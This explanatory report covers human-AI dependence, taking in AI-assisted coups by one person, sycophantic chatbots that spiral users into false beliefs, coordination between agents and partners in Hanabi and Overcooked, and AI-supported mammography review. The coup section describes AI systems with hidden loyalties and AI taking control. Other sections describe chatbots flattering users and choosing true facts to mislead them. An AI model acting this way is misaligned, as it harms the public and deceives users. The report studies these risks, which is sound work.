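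Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In 2016, EASA instead advised each airline to assess the risks and decide for itself. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restored the original recommendation in May 2026, without making it mandatory, mainly because a lone pilot may become incapacitated. The agency cites experience in countries that require a second person, including the United States, China and Japan, as evidence that the practice does not create greater risks than it removes.

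BEA had been more doubtful about what a second person could achieve. Someone else in the cockpit can open the door, and their presence may interrupt a suicidal pilot's thinking, but pilots have deliberately crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them. An extra person also brings a security risk. Still, the second person can be a flight attendant who cannot fly, so this check mostly adds independence.

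An agent could provide some independence by refusing harmful orders while still obeying every order to stop. But if the agent's job is to watch for fraud, a dishonest partner would order it to stop.

### An AI workforce loyal to one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize control of a country. People who tried this in the past needed soldiers, officials and staff, any of whom could refuse, warn others or quietly do the job badly. If AI systems can do the same work and are loyal to the leader, the leader no longer needs these people's cooperation. The loyalty might be open, as with AI systems built to obey the head of an organisation, or hidden, if someone involved in training a model secretly built it in.

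Suppose each helper has a 10% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. A plan that needs 30 helpers then has only a 4% chance of meeting no resistance, while one that needs three has a 73% chance. A thousand copies of the same AI model would add very little resistance, because they would tend to make the same decision. (The percentages are invented, and real helpers do not decide independently either. Soldiers often wait to see what other soldiers do.)

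However, a model trained to refuse this kind of order could be a stronger check than human helpers have been. Its copies are similar, so all of them should refuse, and nobody can bribe them or threaten their families. But this protection disappears if the person giving the orders can also retrain or replace the model. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want rules against helping with coups that apply even to heads of government and company leaders, along with checks for hidden loyalties.

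Critics can also reply that a would-be ruler would face courts, rivals and foreign governments with AI systems of their own. This reply is good if those systems are about equally strong, but it weakens if a single group is far ahead. A would-be ruler who has replaced people with AI also has few people left to check the AI, which could end up in control itself if its loyalty turned out to be false. That risk might deter a cautious person, but a reckless one would expose everyone else to the danger of rule by either the plotter or the AI.

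The argument concerns AI systems that can run large parts of a government or an army, which is far beyond what a developer does with a coding agent. But a similar problem could arise on a smaller scale. A manager who wants to falsify accounts may need a bookkeeper's help, and the bookkeeper may refuse. An agent that serves only the manager would do the bookkeeper's part without objecting.

Hackenburg and colleagues see a related danger that AI persuasion could shift influence to whoever has the best AI, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion might equally help small charities compete with richer rivals.

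Davidson and colleagues are concerned about control by one person whom no one else can overrule, not about human control as such. An agent that answered to nobody would remove the risk of a malicious partner, but nobody could correct it.

### How a pair talks itself into a mistake

A pair can also go wrong without an outsider or any bad intent. Suppose a developer tells a sycophantic agent that they suspect a database is causing a fault. The agent agrees and adds a supporting detail. Reassured, the developer approves a repair, which the agent takes as confirmation of the diagnosis. Both have become more confident without learning anything new about the database. In the off-switch game, asking the person was worthwhile because their decision depended on the value of the action, whereas here it depends on what the agent has just said.

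Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to find out whether it requires a gullible user. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises their beliefs by exactly the amount the evidence seems to justify. The user starts undecided between two possibilities, one true and one false. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, choosing each possibility with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time, and reports on one of them.

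Chandra and colleagues varied how often a chatbot was sycophantic and simulated 10,000 conversations at each level. When impartial, the chatbot picked a fact at random and reported it truthfully. When sycophantic, it made whichever claim best supported the opinion the user had just stated, even if it had to invent the claim. They classed a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

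Each supportive reply multiplies a trusting user's odds that the claim is true by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). One such reply raises their confidence from 50% to 60%, and it passes 99% once supportive replies outnumber opposing ones by 12. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but became significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users ended up certain of the falsehood, because the chatbot amplified whatever they had happened to say early on.

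Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but did not remove it. At least one of the two facts supports the falsehood 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a chatbot that selects true facts to please a mistaken user can usually find one. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user, so that the user knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and tried to work out how sycophantic this one was. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to ignore it. A chatbot that selected true facts misled warned users more than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

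The result for warned users is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. Under Bayesian updating, someone who starts undecided and has an accurate model of their source will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, however long the conversation lasts. The warned user considers every level of sycophancy equally likely, so the rate of spirals, averaged over those levels, can't be much above 1%. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

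Real people don't know exactly how a chatbot chooses its replies. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. On the other hand, the simulated user hears only from the chatbot. A developer can run a test or ask a colleague, and either could break the loop.

### What happens to real people

Biased AI can change people's judgement even when it isn't trained to please them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were so inconsistent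 that leaning towards "sad" was an easy way to predict them. When the researchers trained it on otherwise accurate answers with the same small bias, the bias did not grow.

A new group then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the model's were "sad" about 51% of the time at the start and 61% by the end. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead of the model's, showed no significant change.

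People showed the bias in answers they gave before seeing the AI's view of that case. Recording your own judgement first can't undo what you have absorbed from earlier cases. A reviewer who has worked with the same agent for months may already share its blind spots before opening the next request.

Part of the effect came from labelling answers as an AI's. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers presented other people's answers as an AI's, participants changed their answer in 32% of disagreements.

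An accurate AI had the opposite effect. In a second task, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by about two points, and people who worked only with a biased algorithm, and for longer, drifted further. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. Asking a partner whether the AI has biased them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

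These experiments followed the loop only once, from people to an AI and then to different people. Nobody retrained the model on the second group's answers, so the experiments do not establish that errors keep growing. The tasks were also quick visual judgements for which participants had no other evidence.

Studies of conversations better reflect how people use agents. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, on people who discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Sycophantic replies made participants less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship, but also made them trust the AI more and depend on it more. If users prefer an AI that misleads them, companies can't rely on customer satisfaction to reveal the problem.

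The evidence on longer use is harder to interpret. *Cognitive Conversational Revolution 3* (Neural Horizons, 2026) describes a four-week randomised study of 981 chatbot users by Fang and colleagues. Longer daily use generally went with worse psychological and social outcomes, but people who were lonely to begin with also fared differently, so heavy use may be partly a symptom. Dohnány and colleagues propose that the danger comes from a chatbot's tendencies and a person's existing biases strengthening each other. That would explain why most users come to no harm, but it also makes it hard to predict which pairs are at risk.

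Neural Horizons also reports a benchmark in which leading models handled a false statement much better when it was presented as another person's belief than as the user's own. An agent may therefore give a user a sounder assessment of a colleague's plan than of the user's own.

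## Can an agent trained with one partner work with another?

Suppose two players each press a left or a right button at the same moment, and score a point only if they press the same one. Two agents that practise together soon learn to match. If both happen to press left and score, each becomes a little more likely to press left again, until both always press left. Another pair may settle on right in the same way, and both pairs then score 100%.

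If we then put together one agent from each pair, the chance that they match is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 50%, because each was equally likely to have learned left or right. This is the same as if they chose at random. But 50% is an average across pairings, and an agent that learned left will fail every time with one that learned right, even though neither is faulty.

Watching the partner doesn't always solve the problem. An agent that copies its partner's last press will match a partner who always presses the same button. But if both players copy each other and start on different buttons, they both switch every round and never match.

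A convention, such as "always press left", is a choice that works only because the partner makes the matching one. Agents often learn conventions in self-play, where they practise with copies of themselves. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call these arbitrary habits "handshakes". An agent that works with one person could pick them up too. If a developer says "ship it" to mean the test server, the agent may learn that meaning, but a colleague who covers for the developer may use the same words to mean the live server.

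### Self-play in a shared kitchen

Self-play had produced agents that could beat human experts at Go, so it seemed a natural way to train partners as well. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain why this success may not carry over. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In their example, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 when its opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the agent chooses the option worth 8 with a perfect partner, but gets 1, the worst result available, when the partner errs.

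Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, where two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. They recorded games between people in five kitchen layouts and built two models that imitated human play, one for training and one for testing. One type of agent practised with itself, another in a population of similar agents, and a third with the human model built for training.

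The first two types did very well when paired with copies of themselves and much worse with the test model. With 60 real players, the agent trained with a human model scored higher than the alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and kept bumping into the human until the human gave way.

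Training agents on human play had a smaller advantage over self-play with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated human could not do. A pair can therefore get a decent score because the human does all the adapting.

### Removing the arbitrary choices

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions that only their training partners share. In their opening example, two strangers score only if they choose the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two that trained separately match only one time in nine. Choosing the 0.9-point lever is better because it is the only one a stranger can tell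 apart from the rest.

Their method, Other-Play, trains an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. They applied it to Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints about colour or number. During training, a card that one agent sees as blue may look red to its partner, so the agents cannot agree that "blue" means "play your first card".

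The maximum score in Hanabi is 25. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training, after Hu and colleagues | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

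Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so success with unfamiliar AI partners did not guarantee success with people.

Other-Play cannot remove every private signal. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are relabelled. Programmers must also specify which labels are interchangeable, and identifying these automatically is a hard computing problem. Cui and colleagues avoid this problem by training a sequence of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of that idea without success.

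### Good scores with a partner nobody likes

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows human-written rules. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because it was designed to work with partners it had not trained with. Twenty-nine people each played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which.

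The scores did not differ significantly, though 29 people are too few to show that the two agents were equally good. But participants clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt they understood it better. Even the three who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

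Experienced players disliked Other-Play the most. They normally agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards, while Other-Play assumes a partner who has also trained to play with strangers. Experts are specialised partners too, with more habits that an unfamiliar agent can violate.

Their dislike matters for robustness because it can lead people to give up on an agent, and they are then unlikely to check its work carefully. Some participants reported a low mental workload with Other-Play because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". A company that measured only workload would have counted these low scores as a success.

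*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a 2025 follow-up study of 241 people by the same group, again found that the final score was a weak predictor of which agents people preferred. The variety of an agent's actions and how well it worked with other AI agents were better predictors.

### Practice with bad partners

Another approach, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call Fictitious Co-Play, is to give the agent many practice partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, they trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that the agents would settle on different conventions, and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions, from complete beginners to experts. These partners stayed fixed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

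The agent did much better when its practice partners included beginners as well as experts. Paired with a model of human play, it delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practised only with the 32 fully trained experts. Paired with a partner that acted at random, the first agent delivered 8.6 soups and the second 1.0. Also varying the design of the practice partners' neural networks brought no further improvement.

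In a study of 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher on average than agents trained by self-play or on human data, and people preferred it. This does not show that human data is useless, because the agent that used it learned from a model built on half of the recorded games, and there were only five per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population of training partners.

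Which partners an agent trains with may matter more than how many. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found that most of their agents played well only with partners they had trained with. But an agent trained with one particular rule-based partner also played well with others.

### What if the partner stops moving?

A usually predictable partner may stop in the middle of a task to answer the phone. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, point out that ordinary user studies will rarely catch such cases. If a partner freezes in one game in 1,000, a study of 500 games has a 39% chance of including at least one example. A product that hosts 100,000 games a day would have about 100 such games daily.

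Knott and colleagues borrowed a method from software engineering and wrote tests for rare situations in *Overcooked*. In some, the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent should take over the partner's work. In others, the agent should use an onion from the counter when the partner blocks the supply, or get out of the way when the partner insists on delivering a soup. They chose situations where the right response would be obvious to a person.

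None of the trained agents scored above 65%. On the tests with unusual partners, a hand-written planning program scored 95% when the test required no memory and 75% when it did. The tests can therefore be passed, and learning from practice left gaps that explicit planning avoided.

When the researchers started practice games from positions that had occurred between human players, the agents passed more tests, but their average score with ordinary partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at the average score would have rejected a change that made the agents more robust.

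These tests can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that an agent has none, because they cover only the situations someone thought to write down.

### Practice in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agents practised only with themselves, but in randomly generated kitchens.

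They first used a game much like the one with two buttons. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points by standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, a self-play pair can learn "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. That rule doesn't work when the squares and starting positions change every game, so the agents have to learn something closer to "take the square my partner isn't heading for". Agents trained on these changing layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had never seen, close to an ideal player's 0.955.

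The same method worked in *Overcooked*. Agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero on 100 new kitchens. These included agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, so practice with many partners had not prepared them for a new layout.

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play in two kitchens that were new to their agent but familiar to the agents they compared it with. Their agent outscored the Fictitious Co-Play agent but not E3T, the strongest specialist. But people rated it as more cooperative than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it scored lower because it adapted to people who were playing badly. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much the agent should defer to its partner.

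### When the user has to act too

Language-model agents have an advantage over these game-playing agents because they learned from human writing and can ask what their partner means. They still have to cooperate with the user, especially when the user controls something they cannot access.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with customer support for mobile phones. The agent can look up and change a customer's account, but only the customer, played by another language model, can check the phone's screen or turn off airplane mode.

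Barres and colleagues ran the tasks in three ways to separate failures of reasoning from failures of coordination. In the normal version, the agent has to work out the problem and guide the customer. In the solo version, the agent controls the phone directly. In the third, it gets all the correct steps and only has to guide the customer through them.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved about 52% of the tasks in the solo version but only 34% in the normal version, where it had to work through someone else. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored 25 percentage points lower in the normal version than in the solo version. Both models did better when they had the list of steps, and o4-mini improved more.

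Barres and colleagues emphasise coordination as the bottleneck, but GPT-4.1 lost more than twice as many points to reasoning. The 18 points it lost to coordination also reflect the difficulty of finding out from the customer what was wrong, not just of giving instructions, because the agent in the solo version received a written summary of the problem.

Newer models have almost eliminated both losses on this test. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.1%, so reasoning and coordination errors together account for less than one point. Current agents can guide this simulated customer through a repair, but real customers may be harder to guide.

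### Simulated users are unusual partners

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favourably.

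A helpful simulated user can remove the difficulty that a task was meant to test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user that states its phone number before the agent asks, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would have asked. The paper also finds that the most common failure of simulated users barely shows in the agent's score.

The resulting error can raise or lower an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Developers therefore cannot correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

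Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent could pass tests with simulated users and still serve these customers badly.

Some simulated users make mistakes. Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand and found that the simulated customer had made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones. The figure was 6% for telephone support, where the customer could act only through a simulated phone with a fixed set of functions. That last figure is based on three failures in 50 conversations.

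The problem grows when developers use simulated users to train agents as well as test them, and *UserProxyBench* reports that this has begun. An agent trained this way may learn conventions that suit the simulated user. For example, if every simulated customer volunteers a phone number, the agent has little reason to learn to ask for one. Testing it with the same kind of simulated user would not reveal the gap, just as self-play scores did not reveal a similar gap in Hanabi.

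### What does adapting to one person cost?

Adapting closely to one partner has benefits. In the 2019 *Overcooked* experiments, an agent trained with the exact simulated human it would later play with did better than one trained with a model of other players. An agent that knows how its user works can also ask fewer questions and misread fewer instructions.

Performance drops when the partner changes. Carroll and colleagues also built an agent that planned every move around a detailed model of its partner. It worked well when the partner behaved exactly as modeled, but it got stuck in loops when paired with a model built from other people's games. Both models imitated ordinary people playing the same game, so even a modest difference between partners was enough to make the agent's planning fail.

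In the lever game, a pair that has settled on its own lever scores 1 together, but each member scores 0 with a newcomer who picks the lever that pays 0.9. If the pair uses the 0.9 lever too, they score 0.9 with each other and with the newcomer. Their own lever is better on average only if they play with each other more than 90% of the time.

Learning general habits does not always make an agent much worse with its own partner. In Hanabi, Other-Play lowered the score with the training partner by only 0.04 points and raised the score with strangers by almost 13. Developers should therefore measure the loss before assuming that an agent cannot work well with both its own user and other people.

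Specialising can also erode abilities that an agent already has. Jha and colleagues took an agent that had practised for 3 billion steps in many kitchens and trained it for another 100 million in one. It became better in that kitchen, even with new partners, but worse in unfamiliar kitchens. The agent specialised in a place rather than a person, so the result shows only that a little extra training can erode existing abilities.

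There is much less evidence about language-model agents that adapt to one real user. None of the 2026 studies described here trained an agent on one person's habits over several months and then gave it to someone else. An agent that only keeps notes about its user may be easier to reset than one that has been changed by training.

Average results may understate the harm of changing partners, because a colleague often takes over an agent when its usual user is ill, has resigned or is busy with an emergency. The agent's conventions with that user then fail when nobody is available to explain them. The harm also depends largely on what the agent has learned. A preference for short replies will do a newcomer little harm, but a habit of deleting old files when someone says "tidy up" could do a lot.

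A different problem arises when a person stays in the job but changes habits. The name and account are the same, so the agent has no obvious sign that what it learned is out of date. If it is confident in its model of the user, it may treat the new behaviour as a mistake, like the agent in the earlier example that kept producing the wrong report format for clients.

The person adapts as well. In the 2021 Hanabi study, teams scored higher in their second set of games, even though the agent had changed, probably because people were learning as they played. Someone who has worked with one agent for a year will know which requests it misreads and which of its answers to check. When the company that makes the agent replaces the underlying model, some of that knowledge becomes wrong, and the user may not realise it until they miss an error.

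## Which designs reduce the dependence on one person?

When an agent depends on one user, a designer can send that user fewer decisions, help them judge better, or have another person or system catch mistakes. Each approach has drawbacks, and some designs save so much human work that the person who remains is responsible for more than before.

### Two radiologists or one

Sweden's breast-screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms needed both.

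Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, but radiologists saw the marks only after they had looked at the unmarked images.

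The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the usual two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening, took longer to count, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

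| Result of the MASAI trial | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

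With AI support, radiologists screening for breast cancer did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance.

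Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. They all count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. If the only change had been the drop in interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to about 76%.

The trial is good evidence that AI can direct human attention to where it is most useful. It reduced human work but not the dependence on one person. For about nine in ten women, one radiologist and an AI read the images instead of two radiologists. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, the only radiologist who sees the images also sees that score. In earlier studies of the same software, about one in ten of the cancers found at screening had scored below 10. To limit this risk, the trial let only radiologists with more than two years'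 experience read alone.

In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with an AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. If the AI alone finds about as many cancers, the reason to keep a radiologist must be something else, such as fewer false alarms or protection when the AI malfunctions.

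### Learning which cases to hand over

MASAI used a fixed cut-off, whereas a system that learns to defer learns from past cases which new ones a person should judge. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built such a system, CoDoC, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*.

CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic AI and uses only that AI's confidence score for each image. Its developers train it on past cases for which they know the score, the clinician's decision and whether the patient had the disease. From these, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, and it hands cases to a clinician in the range where clinicians did better. Suppose that at a score of 0.5 the AI was right 60% of the time and clinicians 80%, while at 0.95 the AI was right 97% of the time and clinicians 92%. CoDoC would hand a case scored 0.5 to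 a clinician and leave one scored 0.95 to the AI.

This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when nobody knows how the partners' judgements are related. CoDoC learns that relationship from past cases.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. When CoDoC referred doubtful cases to the usual two-reader process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, or about eight fewer false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but these rates imply about 20%. CoDoC also reduced human readings by about 1.4 per case.

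The researchers tested CoDoC on decisions that radiologists had made years earlier, without the system, on an ordinary mix of cases. Google DeepMind (2023) itself calls the settings "hypothetical". A radiologist who receives only difficult cases might tire sooner or become quicker to suspect cancer. Deferral also needs an AI whose confidence is informative. Dvijotham and colleagues tried five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis, and for two of them no deferral rule could have produced a significant improvement.

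CoDoC, a Google deferral system, does not have to learn one doctor's habits. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* reports that it kept its gains with clinicians who were not in its training data. However, an agent's user can seldom supply enough past cases to fit such a system. Even the 12,169 mammograms used to fit CoDoC included only 243 cancers, and a developer would need years to collect 243 dangerous commands with known outcomes.

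Deferral also creates a new way to fail, because nobody sees the cases that the AI gets wrong with high confidence.

### Show the evidence and hide the verdict

Even when a case reaches a person, the AI can lead them to the wrong answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a kind of help that avoids this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study. Online workers checked 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini model.

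In a study by Jain and colleagues, an AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching answers as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

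They then gave different groups of raters nine kinds of help with the doubtful sentences. The best was a list of search results with quotations from web pages and no opinion from the AI. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

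A possible reason is that a quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

With this evidence, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% when practised raters worked without help. By then the evidence made no significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

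A coding agent could apply the same idea by showing the files a command will delete and the date of the last backup, without adding that the command is safe. However, the agent still chooses what to show, and it can mislead someone even if every fact is true, as the model of sycophantic chatbots showed.

Cognitive forcing tries to change how people think by adding a step that interrupts quick agreement with the AI. For example, people may have to wait for the AI's answer, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. In the original experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people followed wrong advice less often with these steps than when they just saw the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

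Jain and colleagues point out that over-reliance is often a reasonable response to the effort of checking. A forcing step makes people put in some of that effort, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack, which may be why recording a judgement first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. A developer who had to complete such a step 200 times a day would probably learn to do it without thinking, so forcing steps are better suited to rare and important decisions.

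### Does a second person help?

A second person can catch an error, take over from someone who falls ill, or refuse to take part in a crime. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on an identification made by certain biometric systems unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people need the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

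The rule covers remote biometric identification, which compares people with a database, usually without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of a system that searches an audiovisual archive for the faces or voices of particular public figures. According to the European Commission's *Recital 17*, the rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A guard who uses face recognition to check a visitor against that visitor's own record can therefore decide alone.

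EU or national law can also exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can do a person great harm.

The requirement does not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. For these biometric systems, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

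The word "separately" is open to interpretation. The two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator, according to the recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Both also know which match the AI proposed, because they have to confirm it.

Two reviewers who both see the AI's answer can be misled by it in the same way. Suppose each misses 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. But if half of each reviewer's misses happen because the AI's misleading explanations fool everyone who reads them, both miss about 11%. Adding a third reviewer barely helps, because everyone who reads those explanations misses the same 10% of harmful actions.

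In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people watched a simulated drone flight in poor light and decided whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed an AI's opinion. One AI gave its opinion instantly and was right 78% of the time, while the other took about a second or more and was right 90%. The researchers then combined individual answers into simulated teams.

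| When the AI was wrong, after Baker and colleagues | Instant AI | Slower AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of individuals | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy of teams of eight | 74% | 100% |

With the instant AI, even eight people together were wrong about a quarter of the time. Baker and colleagues explain that people followed the instant marker by reflex and so made the same mistakes, while the delay gave them time to form their own view. This fits the idea behind cognitive forcing.

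The experiment cannot show that speed alone caused the difference, because the instant AI was also less accurate. The teams also never met or talked. The score of 100% is surprisingly high, since eight people who are each right 61% of the time and make independent errors would be right about 73% of the time by simple majority. The researchers weighted answers by response time, which may explain part of the gap, so the team scores do not directly measure how correlated the errors were.

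A second approver also helps little if neither person is paying attention. Two people who each stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would together stop only about 25%, even if their errors were independent. If each also refuses 3% of harmless commands, together they refuse almost 6%. And if each is available 95% of the time, both are available about 90% of the time.

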